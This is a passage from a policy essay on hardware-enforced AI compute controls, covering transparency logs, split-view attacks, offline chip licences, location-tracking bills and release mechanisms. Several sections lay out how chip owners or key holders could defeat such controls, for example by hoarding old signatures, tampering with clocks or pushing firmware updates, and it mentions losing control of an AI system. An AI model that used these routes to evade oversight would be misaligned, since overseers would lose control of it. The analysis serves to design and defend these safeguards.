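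Critics also accuse governments of using reviewers to lend approval to powers they already want. Senator Ron Wyden said of the privacy board's 2026 report, "No one should fall for it", and noted that its one remaining member had served in the first Trump administration. Alford (2023), in *The Rouleau Commission's recommendations*, accuses the Canadian inquiry of "laundering" the government's plans for censorship and wider emergency powers. That accusation goes too far given how much awkward evidence Rouleau made public, but dropping the definition would make the Act easier to use. A government is less able to use a reviewer this way if the reviewer must publish the evidence and someone else can challenge the government in court.

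Governments also rarely order inquiries into themselves, a problem that automatic triggers address. Canada's trigger worked well in 2022. But inquiries held only after each use of an off switch would not examine the long years when it isn't used. Drafters would also need to require yearly reports like Britain's and have someone other than the three bodies choose the reviewers and set their terms.

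### A power that lapses with its reviewers

The strictest safeguard against leaving reviewers' seats empty is a rule that ends the power when too many are vacant. None of the emergency and surveillance laws described here includes such a rule for a reviewer that can only report, and such rules appear to be rare or unknown elsewhere. The vacancies on the privacy board had no legal effect on Section 702, which stayed in force for more than a year after the board lost its quorum.

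Laws that require approval in advance come close to making a power lapse when no one is available to review it. In Britain, ministers cannot bring an ordinary warrant into force without judicial commissioners. When the pandemic threatened to cause a shortage of commissioners in 2020, Parliament allowed temporary appointments and let ministers extend the three-day limit for urgent warrants to as much as 12 working days. Even under this system, lawmakers chose to loosen the review so that the power would not lapse.

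American law also has many quorum rules that suspend a body's powers when it has too few members. The National Labor Relations Board could not issue final decisions for nearly a year after President Trump dismissed a member, according to National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026). These rules differ from one that would suspend an agency's powers because its overseer is missing.

The privacy board has lacked a quorum for at least eight of its nearly 19 years as an independent agency, including its first four and a half. With those vacancies, a strict lapse rule would have suspended Section 702 for much of its life. Presidents would probably have filled the seats quickly if a surveillance power they valued depended on it, but anyone able to block appointments could then end the power, as with the sanctions reviewers discussed earlier. A grace period of perhaps three months, with a senior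 judge filling any seat still empty at the end, would reduce that risk without letting the power run unsupervised for years.

### What a reviewer's report can prove

A report that finds misuse is usually strong evidence, because the reviewer has seen documents that officials would rather have kept private. Reviewers mostly see what the agency records, so a report that finds no misuse is much weaker evidence. The privacy board's staff reported that the FBI followed the search rules 98.5% of the time. At that rate, about 110 of the 7,413 recorded searches for Americans in 2025 would have broken the rules, but the rate doesn't cover searches that the FBI failed to record. The staff also reported that the Justice Department now treats use of the FBI's filtering tool as a search, so the FBI has to log it.

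Reviewers also repeat some agency assurances in such reports without testing them. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the Justice Department told the board that it was applying the wider definition of a service provider only to the services Congress had in mind. That may well be true, but the report is better evidence on points where staff compared the agency's account with its files.

Reviewers with full access can still disagree about what the facts mean. The privacy board split three to two in both 2014 and 2023, and Rouleau and the appeal judges reached opposite conclusions about the same nine days, partly from the same documents. The records a reviewer uncovers are therefore often more useful than the reviewer's verdict to anyone deciding whether to renew a power.

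## Public logs for every use of an authorization key

Reviewers usually depend on records kept by the agency they are reviewing. A transparency log makes such records much harder to rewrite, because anyone who has saved a short summary of the log can detect a change to an old entry. For an AI off switch, the log could hold every signature that lets the hardware run, and the chips could reject any signature missing from it.

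### How the log works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

A Merkle tree lets a reader check one log entry without having all the others. If the operator instead published a single hash of the whole log, the reader would need every entry. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result. It does the same for C and D, then joins the two results and hashes them. This last hash is called the root, and a change to any entry would change it.

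To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, joins the result with the hash of D and hashes again, then does the same with the combined hash. If the final hash matches the root, C is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other entries.

The operator can also prove that the log has only grown. If it reaches eight entries, the new root is the hash of the old root joined with the combined hash of E to H. A reader who kept the old root needs only that combined hash to calculate the new one. If the operator had altered or deleted A, the result would not match the published root. Logs of less convenient sizes need a few more hashes, but the method is the same.

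At regular intervals, the operator signs a "tree head", which contains the number of entries, the time and the root. The signature prevents the operator from later denying that it published that version.

Three bodies that each sign once a week would make 156 entries a year, or 1,560 after ten years. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), a draft standard, handles uneven trees by splitting the entries at the largest power of two below the total and repeating the process on each side. The first split puts 1,024 entries on one side and 536 on the other. Proving that an entry is in the log takes 11 hashes, or 352 bytes, for all but the newest 24 entries, which need six or seven hashes. Proving that the log grew correctly in its last week, from 1,557 entries to 1,560, takes seven hashes.

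A log this small would fit easily on a phone, so people could download all of it. The short proofs would mainly help the chips, which should not have to store or process ten years of entries to check one permission.

### Two versions of the same log

These proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs. Suppose the three bodies publicly halt all AI hardware but secretly sign a permission for one favoured data centre. The operator could give the chips in that data centre a tree containing the permission and give everyone else a tree without it. Engineers call this a split view, and each tree would pass every check described so far.

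Anyone who compares the two versions can expose the fraud. If two signed tree heads have the same number of entries but different roots, they prove that the operator cheated. If the numbers differ, a reader can ask the operator to prove that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the operator cannot do. To avoid detection, the operator would have to keep the two audiences from ever comparing their tree heads.

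Laurie's article *Certificate Transparency*, written while he was at Google, calls this comparison the only monitoring task that is not straightforward. It suggests that browsers "gossip" by passing recent log data to the websites they visit, which would pass it on to other visitors. Gossip would work badly for AI chips because a data centre's owner controls which messages its chips send and receive.

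Independent witnesses are a better fit. Each witness remembers the last tree head it approved and signs a new one only after checking that the log has grown correctly. An honest witness will not sign two conflicting versions, so chips can protect themselves by requiring signatures from several witnesses. If there are *n* witnesses and chips require *t* signatures, a dishonest operator needs the help of at least 2*t* − *n* dishonest witnesses to maintain a split view. With nine witnesses, the choice looks like this:

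| Witness signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Missing witnesses that would stop the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 |

Requiring more signatures protects better against fraud but makes an accidental halt more likely. If chips required seven, a cyberattack or cable failure that cut off three witnesses could stop the world's industrial AI hardware, even if all three bodies wanted it to run. Six seems a reasonable compromise if the witnesses are in different countries and use different software.

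### Why websites adopted logs

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers trust certificates from several hundred companies and agencies, called certificate authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site.

In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates. Laurie recounts that on 28 August an attacker used one of them to intercept the traffic of multiple users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the break-in since at least 19 July. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar lacked records of them all. The company went bankrupt in September. When browsers stopped trusting its certificates, Dutch government services failed, and for a time people could not complete car sales or clear customs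 electronically.

That November, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed putting every certificate in a public log and having websites send browsers proof that their certificates were logged. The aim was to make it very difficult for anyone to issue a certificate without the site's owner finding out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued a specification for the scheme, called Certificate Transparency, in 2013 as *RFC 6962*. Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent wrongful certificates, but it lets the people affected find them.

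The designers first wanted each certificate to carry a full proof of inclusion. But an operator who keeps copies of a log in several places may need hours or days to resynchronize them after a fault, and certificate authorities would not wait that long. The log therefore returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, and the browser accepts that promise in place of the proof.

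AI permissions could avoid this compromise because the bodies would know the timetable years ahead. The bodies could publish each permission a few days before its week began, so that chips could require the full proof and readers would have time to object. But publishing early would slow a halt. If permissions were published three days early, the hardware could run for up to ten days after the bodies decided to stop it.

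### What the logs exposed and what readers missed

In September 2015 Google learned that Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued an unauthorized certificate for google.com. SecurityWeek reports that the certificate was found in the transparency logs, where Google's Chrome browser already required one class of certificate to be recorded. Symantec said it had been testing, and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge.

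*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec checked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Its first disclosure had covered less than 1% of the total. From June 2016, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

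In January 2017, a post on a public mailing list identified more questionable Symantec certificates. The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's old certificates, and Symantec agreed to sell the business. Certificates issued before June 2016 were to stop working in April 2018, and the rest about six months later. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the older ones as the most at risk. Full logging also began in June 2016, so this may be partly because outsiders could check the later certificates more easily.

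The logs affected Symantec largely because Google could act on what they contained, since websites would not buy certificates that Chrome rejected. Nobody has similar power over three international bodies, and chips that accept only those bodies' signatures cannot use a competitor's. A log of AI permissions would therefore need a court or member states willing to act on what readers found.

Ten years after the google.com case, readers of the logs missed a series of wrongly issued certificates for more than 18 months. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates that covered 1.1.1.1, an address Cloudflare uses for its public DNS service. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no evidence of misuse.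 The risk was limited because Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, since it runs transparency logs and sells a service that warns customers about wrongful certificates. But its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and they were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its own domains. It also had too many names and certificates to review by hand. When outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, Cloudflare's staff misclassified the first two reports. They began investigating about half an hour after a third report appeared on a public mailing list.

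Most DNS software does not require proof that a certificate is in a log, so Fina could have issued working certificates without logging them. Cloudflare called the discovery "a lucky one" for that reason.

As Laurie wrote, "Logs are useful only if someone is watching them." A log of AI permissions would be much easier to watch than the certificate logs, since it would gain only three entries a week. The greater danger would be that people get bored after years of identical entries. Software could raise an alarm whenever an expected entry was late or unusual, so people would need to read only the exceptions. Chip owners would have a strong financial reason to study a refusal but little reason to object to a permission that ignored a real danger, so safety researchers or a paid reviewer would have to watch for that mistake.

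### Logs of secret orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public log for decisions that officials need to keep secret. The log covers American court orders that make technology companies hand over data about criminal suspects. Courts often seal these orders so that suspects do not learn of them. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but judges forget about many of the orders, which then stay secret indefinitely. The log extends a proposal by Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, to attach a public cover sheet to each sealed order.

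The design relies on commitments. To commit to a secret order, a judge's computer adds a long random number to the text and publishes the hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but once the judge releases the text and the random number, anyone can check that they match the hash. The random number keeps outsiders from finding the text by hashing likely guesses.

The log receives entries at three stages:

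1. When a judge approves an order, the court posts a commitment to it and at least the date on which the seal expires.
2. When investigators send the order to a company, they post a commitment to their request and a proof that it is consistent with the order.
3. When the company responds, it posts a commitment to the data and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Investigators could show, for example, that the email address in their request is the one the judge approved, without disclosing the address. Such a proof would normally reveal which order they were using. To hide that, they could prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

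Courts can also publish national totals without revealing any judge's figures. A judge who approved seven orders picks 12 random-looking numbers that add up to seven and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. Each court adds up the numbers it receives, and the 12 sums add up to the national total. No one can recover an individual judge's figure unless all 12 courts pool what they received.

The public would therefore see that orders exist, roughly when judges approved them, when they should become public, and whether later steps are consistent with them. The suspects' identities and the data would stay hidden. But in a district with few orders, a single entry could warn criminals that a judge had approved surveillance, so Frankle and colleagues let a judge sign anonymously as a member of a larger group.

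The system seems practical. In tests on one computer with made-up data, calculating a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. The most complex proofs took a couple of minutes to create and about a third of a second to check. In a statement published by MIT CSAIL (2018), the university laboratory where several of the researchers worked, Smith called it a "proof of concept" and hoped courts would adopt it.

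Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that the log matches events. If investigators and a company colluded, they could post nothing. The researchers propose that a judge check the log when the data appear as evidence at trial, but most intelligence never reaches trial. Officials can also leave an activity out of the definition of a loggable event, as happened with the filtering searches under Section 702.

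*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, applies similar methods to the surveillance court, some of whose legal rulings are secret. If the government eventually released the ruling of March 2026, a commitment to it would let readers check that nobody had altered the text. The commitment alone would not tell the public what the ruling means.

### Permissions that work only if they are public

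Buterin treats publishing the signatures on a blockchain as optional, but his all-or-nothing rule works only if everyone can obtain them. Otherwise the three bodies could give the week's signatures privately to one data centre and leave the rest of the world's hardware switched off.

With a dedicated log, a chip would make three checks before running for another week:

1. The permission names the current week and carries valid signatures from all three bodies.
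2. Enough witnesses have signed a recent tree head.
3. The inclusion proof leads from the permission to the root in that tree head.

A permission missing from the log would then have no effect, even if all three bodies had signed it. A thief who stole all three keys would also have to publish the forged permission to use it, and the bodies would see it. This is a major advantage over the court system, where a company can hand over data without checking any log. A properly built chip would not run unless the permission was in the log.

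The log must publish the signatures themselves, since a cryptographic commitment to them would be useless to other chip owners. An operator could still cheat by putting only a permission's hash in the tree and keeping the permission secret, because the inclusion proof would work anyway. To prevent this, witnesses should download each new entry and publish their own copy before they sign.

An advantage of a public blockchain is that thousands of computers already keep and compare copies. Laurie dismissed such systems in 2014 as wasteful, and objected that users must trust whoever controls the agreement on what the chain contains. The first objection is weaker for Ethereum, which abandoned its energy-intensive method in 2022, but the second still partly applies. Checking a blockchain's agreement directly would also be demanding for a small security chip, which is probably why Buterin mentions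 a zero-knowledge proof. With the kind of proof that Frankle and colleagues used, anyone who kept the secret numbers from the initial setup could forge proofs. A small log with named witnesses would be simpler to build and inspect, though it would depend on fewer institutions.

Several parts of this design have no known published source for AI hardware:

| Part of the design | Basis |
|---|---|
| Chips require proof that signatures are public | Published as an option by Buterin |
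| Tree proofs, and rejection of unlogged items | Published by Laurie, and used by browsers in a modified form |
| Commitments to secret decisions | Published by Frankle and colleagues for courts |
| Chips check witness signatures, and witnesses copy every entry | Inference from how logs work |
| A weekly place for each body's decision, with reasons for refusal | Inference, partly based on the design for courts |

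### Recording a refusal

A body halts the hardware by withholding its signature, so a log that recorded only signatures would show a halt as a gap. The gap could mean that the body had seen a danger, lost its key or suffered a power cut.

The log could instead reserve one numbered entry for each body every week. In week 520, for example, entries 1,558 to 1,560 would belong to the three bodies in a fixed order. Each body would have to record either a permission or a refusal with reasons. If a body missed the deadline, the operator would enter "no decision received", so readers could tell a refusal from a failure to respond.

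The design for courts contains a partial precedent. Frankle and colleagues mostly describe logging orders that judges approve, but in their formal protocol a judge posts a commitment to every decision, including rejections. They also assume that judges will follow the protocol. That assumption is much less safe for the bodies that control an off switch, because the log is supposed to check their conduct.

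Cryptography can make an unlogged permission useless, but it can't make anyone explain a refusal. If chips stop whenever a signature is missing, the body that issues signatures can shut them down by withholding one, without giving a reason. Making chips run unless they receive a refusal would be worse, since a data centre's owner could block the message.

The numbered places could avoid this problem if a chip required a fresh tree head every week and checked all three places in it. The owner could not hide a refusal by withholding the tree head, because the chip would stop without it. Designers could then let the chip keep running through one week of silence from a single body, but stop it at once for a recorded refusal. A body that wanted an immediate halt would have to record its refusal. However, an attacker who disabled one body during a real emergency could gain an extra week of computing.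 People who fear a fast-moving catastrophe might reasonably reject this design and rely on legal penalties for unexplained silence.

Some reasons for using the key would be too dangerous to publish immediately, such as the details of a method for escaping an AI company's controls. The body could instead publish a general category, a release date for the full statement, and a cryptographic commitment that would later show whether the statement had been changed. But nobody could check the commitment if the body destroyed the statement, so an outside reviewer should receive a copy the same day. The reviewer could also judge whether the danger was real, which the log cannot prove.

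A body that kept refusing during a year-long halt would have to make 52 weekly entries, and its staff would probably start copying the previous week's reasons. A full statement every month, with a short confirmation in the weeks between, might give readers more to assess.

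## Building expiry into AI chips

A chip can check whether a permission is still valid and stop computing if it isn't, so an expiry date can take effect without a vote, a court or an inspector. In January 2024 two groups of researchers suggested using this to make smuggled AI chips useless, an idea known as offline licensing. Later that year, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described a minimal version that chipmakers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.

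Petrie thought chipmakers might manage this within a year, but none is known to have done it. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some processor features, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### A licence that runs down

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identity number of that chip, and the licence's own number. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip then works through these steps:

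1. At start-up, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a usage meter. Otherwise it reports an error and does no computing.
4. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

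The method is called offline because the owner can carry the file to a chip with no internet connection. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been running.

The permanent record stops an owner from using one licence repeatedly. It can't be kept in ordinary memory, because the owner could restore an earlier copy. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not repair. He thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, which limits how short the licences can be.

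His example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second would last about 588,000 seconds, or just under a week. If each licence burned one eFuse, weekly licences would use 261 eFuses in five years. A chip with only 100 would need licences that last at least 18 days. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it is switched off, so if it restarted 20 times in five years and wasted half a licence each time, each licence would need to last just over 20 days.

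The longer licences last, the more slowly chips shut down after a regulator stops issuing them. If a regulator stopped issuing 18-day licences, and the chips ran constantly with their renewal dates spread evenly, about 61% would still be running a week later. Owners could also save up licences, and ten spare ones would last six months. Petrie responds that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

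He also concedes that owners might tamper with the hardware, the meter or the halting mechanism, and that thieves might steal the regulator's or the manufacturer's key. He expects physical attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a reasonable guess, but it will be untested until someone builds the system and pays experts to try to break it.

### Thousands of locks instead of one

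A determined attacker needs to defeat only one check in the firmware design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in each new chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary operation and has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To refill it, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the holder of the authorization key to be signed. Each signature is valid only for that random number, so licences can't be reused.

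Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a leading AI chip. He also describes a variant that burns one memory bit for each licence, so 2,000 bits would cover daily licences for five years. The 18-day minimum therefore comes from adapting existing chips, and a chip designed for licensing could avoid it. These are only calculations, though, and Petrie accepts that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. New chips also take years to design, and replacing those already in use takes longer.

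In the later design, the manufacturer fixes who has authority over the chip by building the public half of the authorization key into the circuit, where no firmware update can change it. This protects owners and regulators from anyone who tries to substitute another key. But if every copy of the secret half is lost, the chips permanently stop working, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in widely separated places.

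Researchers disagree about who should authorize chips to keep running. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that chips could need regular authorization from their computing provider. In a 2024 paper, Petrie argued against letting chipmakers decide on licenses, because refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity. A computing provider would have a similar conflict of interest, since it earns money only while the chips run.

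### Location checks and the bills in Congress

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on locating chips rather than switching them off. In the method researchers discuss most, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location.

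A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden country if the measurements can't rule that out. That is tolerable if the result is an inspection, but it would be much harsher if the chip stopped working automatically.

In 2025 Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven colleagues introduced that May, dealt only with the chips' location (Reuters, 2025). A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not compel companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules. But it told the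 Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* notes.

In early December 2026 the bill, which would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring, was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill with two other chip measures. Congress had yet to pass the defence bill, and the White House had not endorsed the three measures in November (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

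Foster has since returned to the other half of his plan. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he will propose a law next year requiring a licence to operate advanced chips, with each chip checking its licence before going online. He said a scandal over alleged smuggling by one of Nvidia's customers had increased his colleagues' support for the location bill. If Congress passed both laws, the United States would move from locating chips to licensing them within a few years. The votes would be open, but the laws would create a national system for enforcing trade rules, not an international switch for emergencies.

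The chip industry's main objection has been that the technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, complains that trade groups want proof that the technology works worldwide before it can be required, but oppose deploying it, which would provide that proof.

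Nvidia itself weakened the objection on 30 November 2026, when it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports which chips they have and where. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is good evidence that tracking works with cooperative customers, but it is little evidence about whether a lock would hold against an owner who wants to break it.

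The dispute about smuggling is also about its scale. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets. Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was tiny compared with China's own capacity. Both claims could be roughly right, but only a large problem would justify a licence for every chip.

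Nvidia has a stronger objection to shut-off mechanisms. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote on the company's blog that its chips should have no "kill switches", because any built-in way to disable a chip is a target for hackers and hostile states. He compared such proposals to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device designed to let the government listen in, which the public rejected. O'Gara and colleagues, who support more research on chip controls, also treat the Clipper chip as a warning.

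A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, the chip Nvidia had made for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Beijing has its own reasons to discourage reliance on American chips, so the accusation is poor evidence that a backdoor exists. But any country would be right to worry about buying hardware that a rival government could turn off.

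### One chip at a time or all at once

That worry applies mainly to permissions for individual chips. Petrie's first design was meant to help enforce export controls, and he suggests that a licence application could include the chip's owner, purpose and location. A regulator can then cut off a stolen chip without affecting anyone else, but it can also use that power against a company that has offended the government, or a country during a trade dispute.

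Buterin's weekly signature would contain no chip number, so it couldn't be used to single anyone out. Because this scope limit is written in code, it doesn't depend on a judge's reading of "industrial-scale" or on an official's good faith, and it would keep working even if the people in charge changed.

The drawback is that the signers could not shut down a single dangerous project on its own. If one laboratory lost control of an AI system, they would have to shut down every data centre to stop it, and they might hesitate for too long. The switch would not work against smugglers either, because a smuggled chip would receive the same signature as any other. Governments that mostly want to enforce export controls therefore have little reason to build it.

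The renewals that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for their "pause button" fall between the two. An authority would approve or deny each request according to current risk, the owner's legal status and compliance with safety rules, and it could approve requests automatically in normal times. If it used only grounds based on risk and applied them equally, the renewals would be more precise than Buterin's switch and fairer than an export licence. But each chip would need its own permission, so only the law would prevent the authority from deciding on other grounds.

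| Scheme | What one permission covers | Whom the signers can refuse | What prevents selective use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's 2024 licences | One chip | Any owner | Export law |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' renewals | One chip | Owners who fail set tests | Rules about the tests |
| Buterin's signatures | All chips | Everyone or no one | The check itself |

Another way to limit a selective power is to let the people it affects share in the decision to renew it. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a licence that lets a single AI agent operate for one "governance period". People affected by the agent then contribute money for or against renewal. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each total, so many small supporters can outweigh one rich opponent. Five people who give 4 units each produce a score of 100, while one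 person who gives 36 produces a score of 36. The agent stops if its lead falls too low.

This makes renewal a real decision with an opposition, unlike the votes in El Salvador. But it is unsuitable for an off switch, and Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from their scheme. They also leave open how to stop the agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

Better security can undermine an all-or-nothing rule. Petrie's later design requires a separate signature on each block's random number, so a key holder can refuse to sign for a single block. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage if a key is stolen. If each batch went to a different region, whoever held the keys could switch off the chips in one region. Petrie recommends both features only as protection against attackers, and the possibility of using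 them selectively is an inference from his design.

Without random numbers, Buterin's scheme would need another way to reject old signatures. If a chip accepted any weekly signature newer than the last one it used, an owner could leave chips in a warehouse for two years, collect the 104 signatures that everyone else had used, and run those chips through a two-year halt. To prevent this, each chip would need a way to check the date, or at least that a signature was recent. This too is an inference, but it suggests that a trusted clock is much more important to an all-or-nothing switch than to Petrie's licences.

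### Why the chips stop when the law ends

All these schemes stop the hardware when permission runs out. Petrie explains that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip therefore has to stop unless it receives a message, which engineers call a deadman's switch.

This is why a sunset clause for the controlling body would halt computing instead of freeing it. The fuses in Petrie's first design could have the same effect on a smaller scale. Once a chip has burned its last fuse, it can't record another licence, so a strict version of the design would shut it down permanently, even if the regulator still wanted it to run.

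Restrictions built into a chip don't lift automatically when the law behind them expires, so someone would have to build the release into the hardware before it was sold, using a clock, a count or a signature.

### A clock, a counter or a second key

The three methods here are inferences from components that researchers have described, not published designs for an off switch.

The first option is a clock that gives each chip a release date, after which it would no longer need a licence to run. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using a secure clock to stop a chip that has gone too long without a licence, so the same clock might serve both purposes. But owners would gain from slowing the clock to extend a licence, and from speeding it up to reach the release date early. A chip could instead take the time from an authenticated satellite signal, although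 the data centre would need antennas and the chips would depend on whoever ran the satellites.

A release date also lets owners wait for the control to end. A company that expects a halt to outlast the mandate could store its chips and restart a dangerous project on the day the control ended. A halt would achieve less the closer the release date was.

Releasing each chip a fixed time after its manufacture would reduce this problem, because the oldest chips do little of the world's computing. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth were steady and nobody retired old chips, chips more than five years old would supply about 1.6% of the total. If chips were released after five years, a two-year halt would end with the release of all chips that were at least three years old when it began. Those chips would have supplied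 about 8% of the total at that point.

A five-year release would therefore allow a 90% cut for two years, the low end of what Buterin wants, but not a 99% cut. This result depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled only every two years, about 35% of it would be free by the end of the halt.

The second method is a lifetime usage count. A chip that had run for, say, 2.7 × 10^17 cycles, or about five years of constant use at the assumed speed, would no longer need permission to run. O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that can only go up and that keep their value when the power is off. They suggest saving the value to lasting memory about once an hour, which would mean about 44,000 saves over five years. Unlike a clock, such a counter wouldn't advance during a halt, so owners couldn't wait it out. But a permanent halt would therefore never release the chips, which is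 the abuse that a release is supposed to prevent.

The third method is a release key. The chip would accept a one-time signature from a separate group of trustees, perhaps senior judges from several countries, and then run permanently without restrictions. Unlike a clock or a counter, trustees could tell whether the mandate had ended, but they could also be bribed, threatened or wrong. With nine trustees and five signatures required, any five could unlock the chips in the middle of an emergency or keep them locked by refusing to sign. Requiring seven signatures would make an early release harder but would let three trustees block a proper one.

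| Method | If the controlling body disappears or won't end a halt | During a justified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Release date on a trusted clock | Chips are free from that date | Owners can wait for the date |
| Lifetime usage count | Idle chips stay locked | Owners can't wait it out |
| Release key | Chips are free if enough trustees sign | Trustees could end the halt early |

Under Buterin's scheme, trustees could keep the hardware running after the mandate lapsed, without a new kind of chip. Before the mandate began, the three bodies would sign permissions for the two years after it was due to end and leave them with the trustees, which would take only 312 signatures. If the mandate lapsed, the trustees would publish the permissions, giving owners and governments time to arrange something permanent. If legislators renewed the mandate, the trustees would have to destroy the old permissions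 and collect new ones. The chips would again need a trusted clock, because otherwise a thief could use the stored permissions during a real emergency.

Postponing a release would be much harder than granting one, because owners control which messages reach their chips and would not deliver one that delayed the release. But while the mandate was in force, the controlling body could put a later release date in the next weekly permission, which owners must load to keep their chips working. The treaty could allow this after a proper renewal vote, but should require a different key to sign the new date. Otherwise the body could extend its own control every week without anyone else's approval.

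### Whoever signs the firmware

Anyone who can change a chip's firmware can change even a well-designed release date. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip reads the regulator's public key from its firmware and accepts any firmware the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore issue an update that moved the release date from 2031 to 2041, replaced the regulator's key with another government's, or added a chip number to a permission so that it no longer covered every device. A government that could give the manufacturer orders, or steal its signing key, could do the same.

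Owners would have little defence. Firmware normally includes "rollback" protection, which permanently records the lowest version a chip may run. This stops attackers from reinstalling an old version with a known flaw, but it would also stop an owner from going back to the version with the earlier date. Owners might refuse the update, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a countermeasure in which a chip stops working if its version is too old.

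Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that the governing body authorize firmware updates and ensure that they don't weaken enforcement. This protects against owners and careless manufacturers, but not against the governing body itself, since an update that delayed or deleted a release date would strengthen enforcement.

Some researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip enforces rules that governments can update. In the basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), every approver must sign any change to the rules. The approvers would most likely be major states or groups of states. Each version of the rules expires after a limited time, such as three months, unless a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, extends it.

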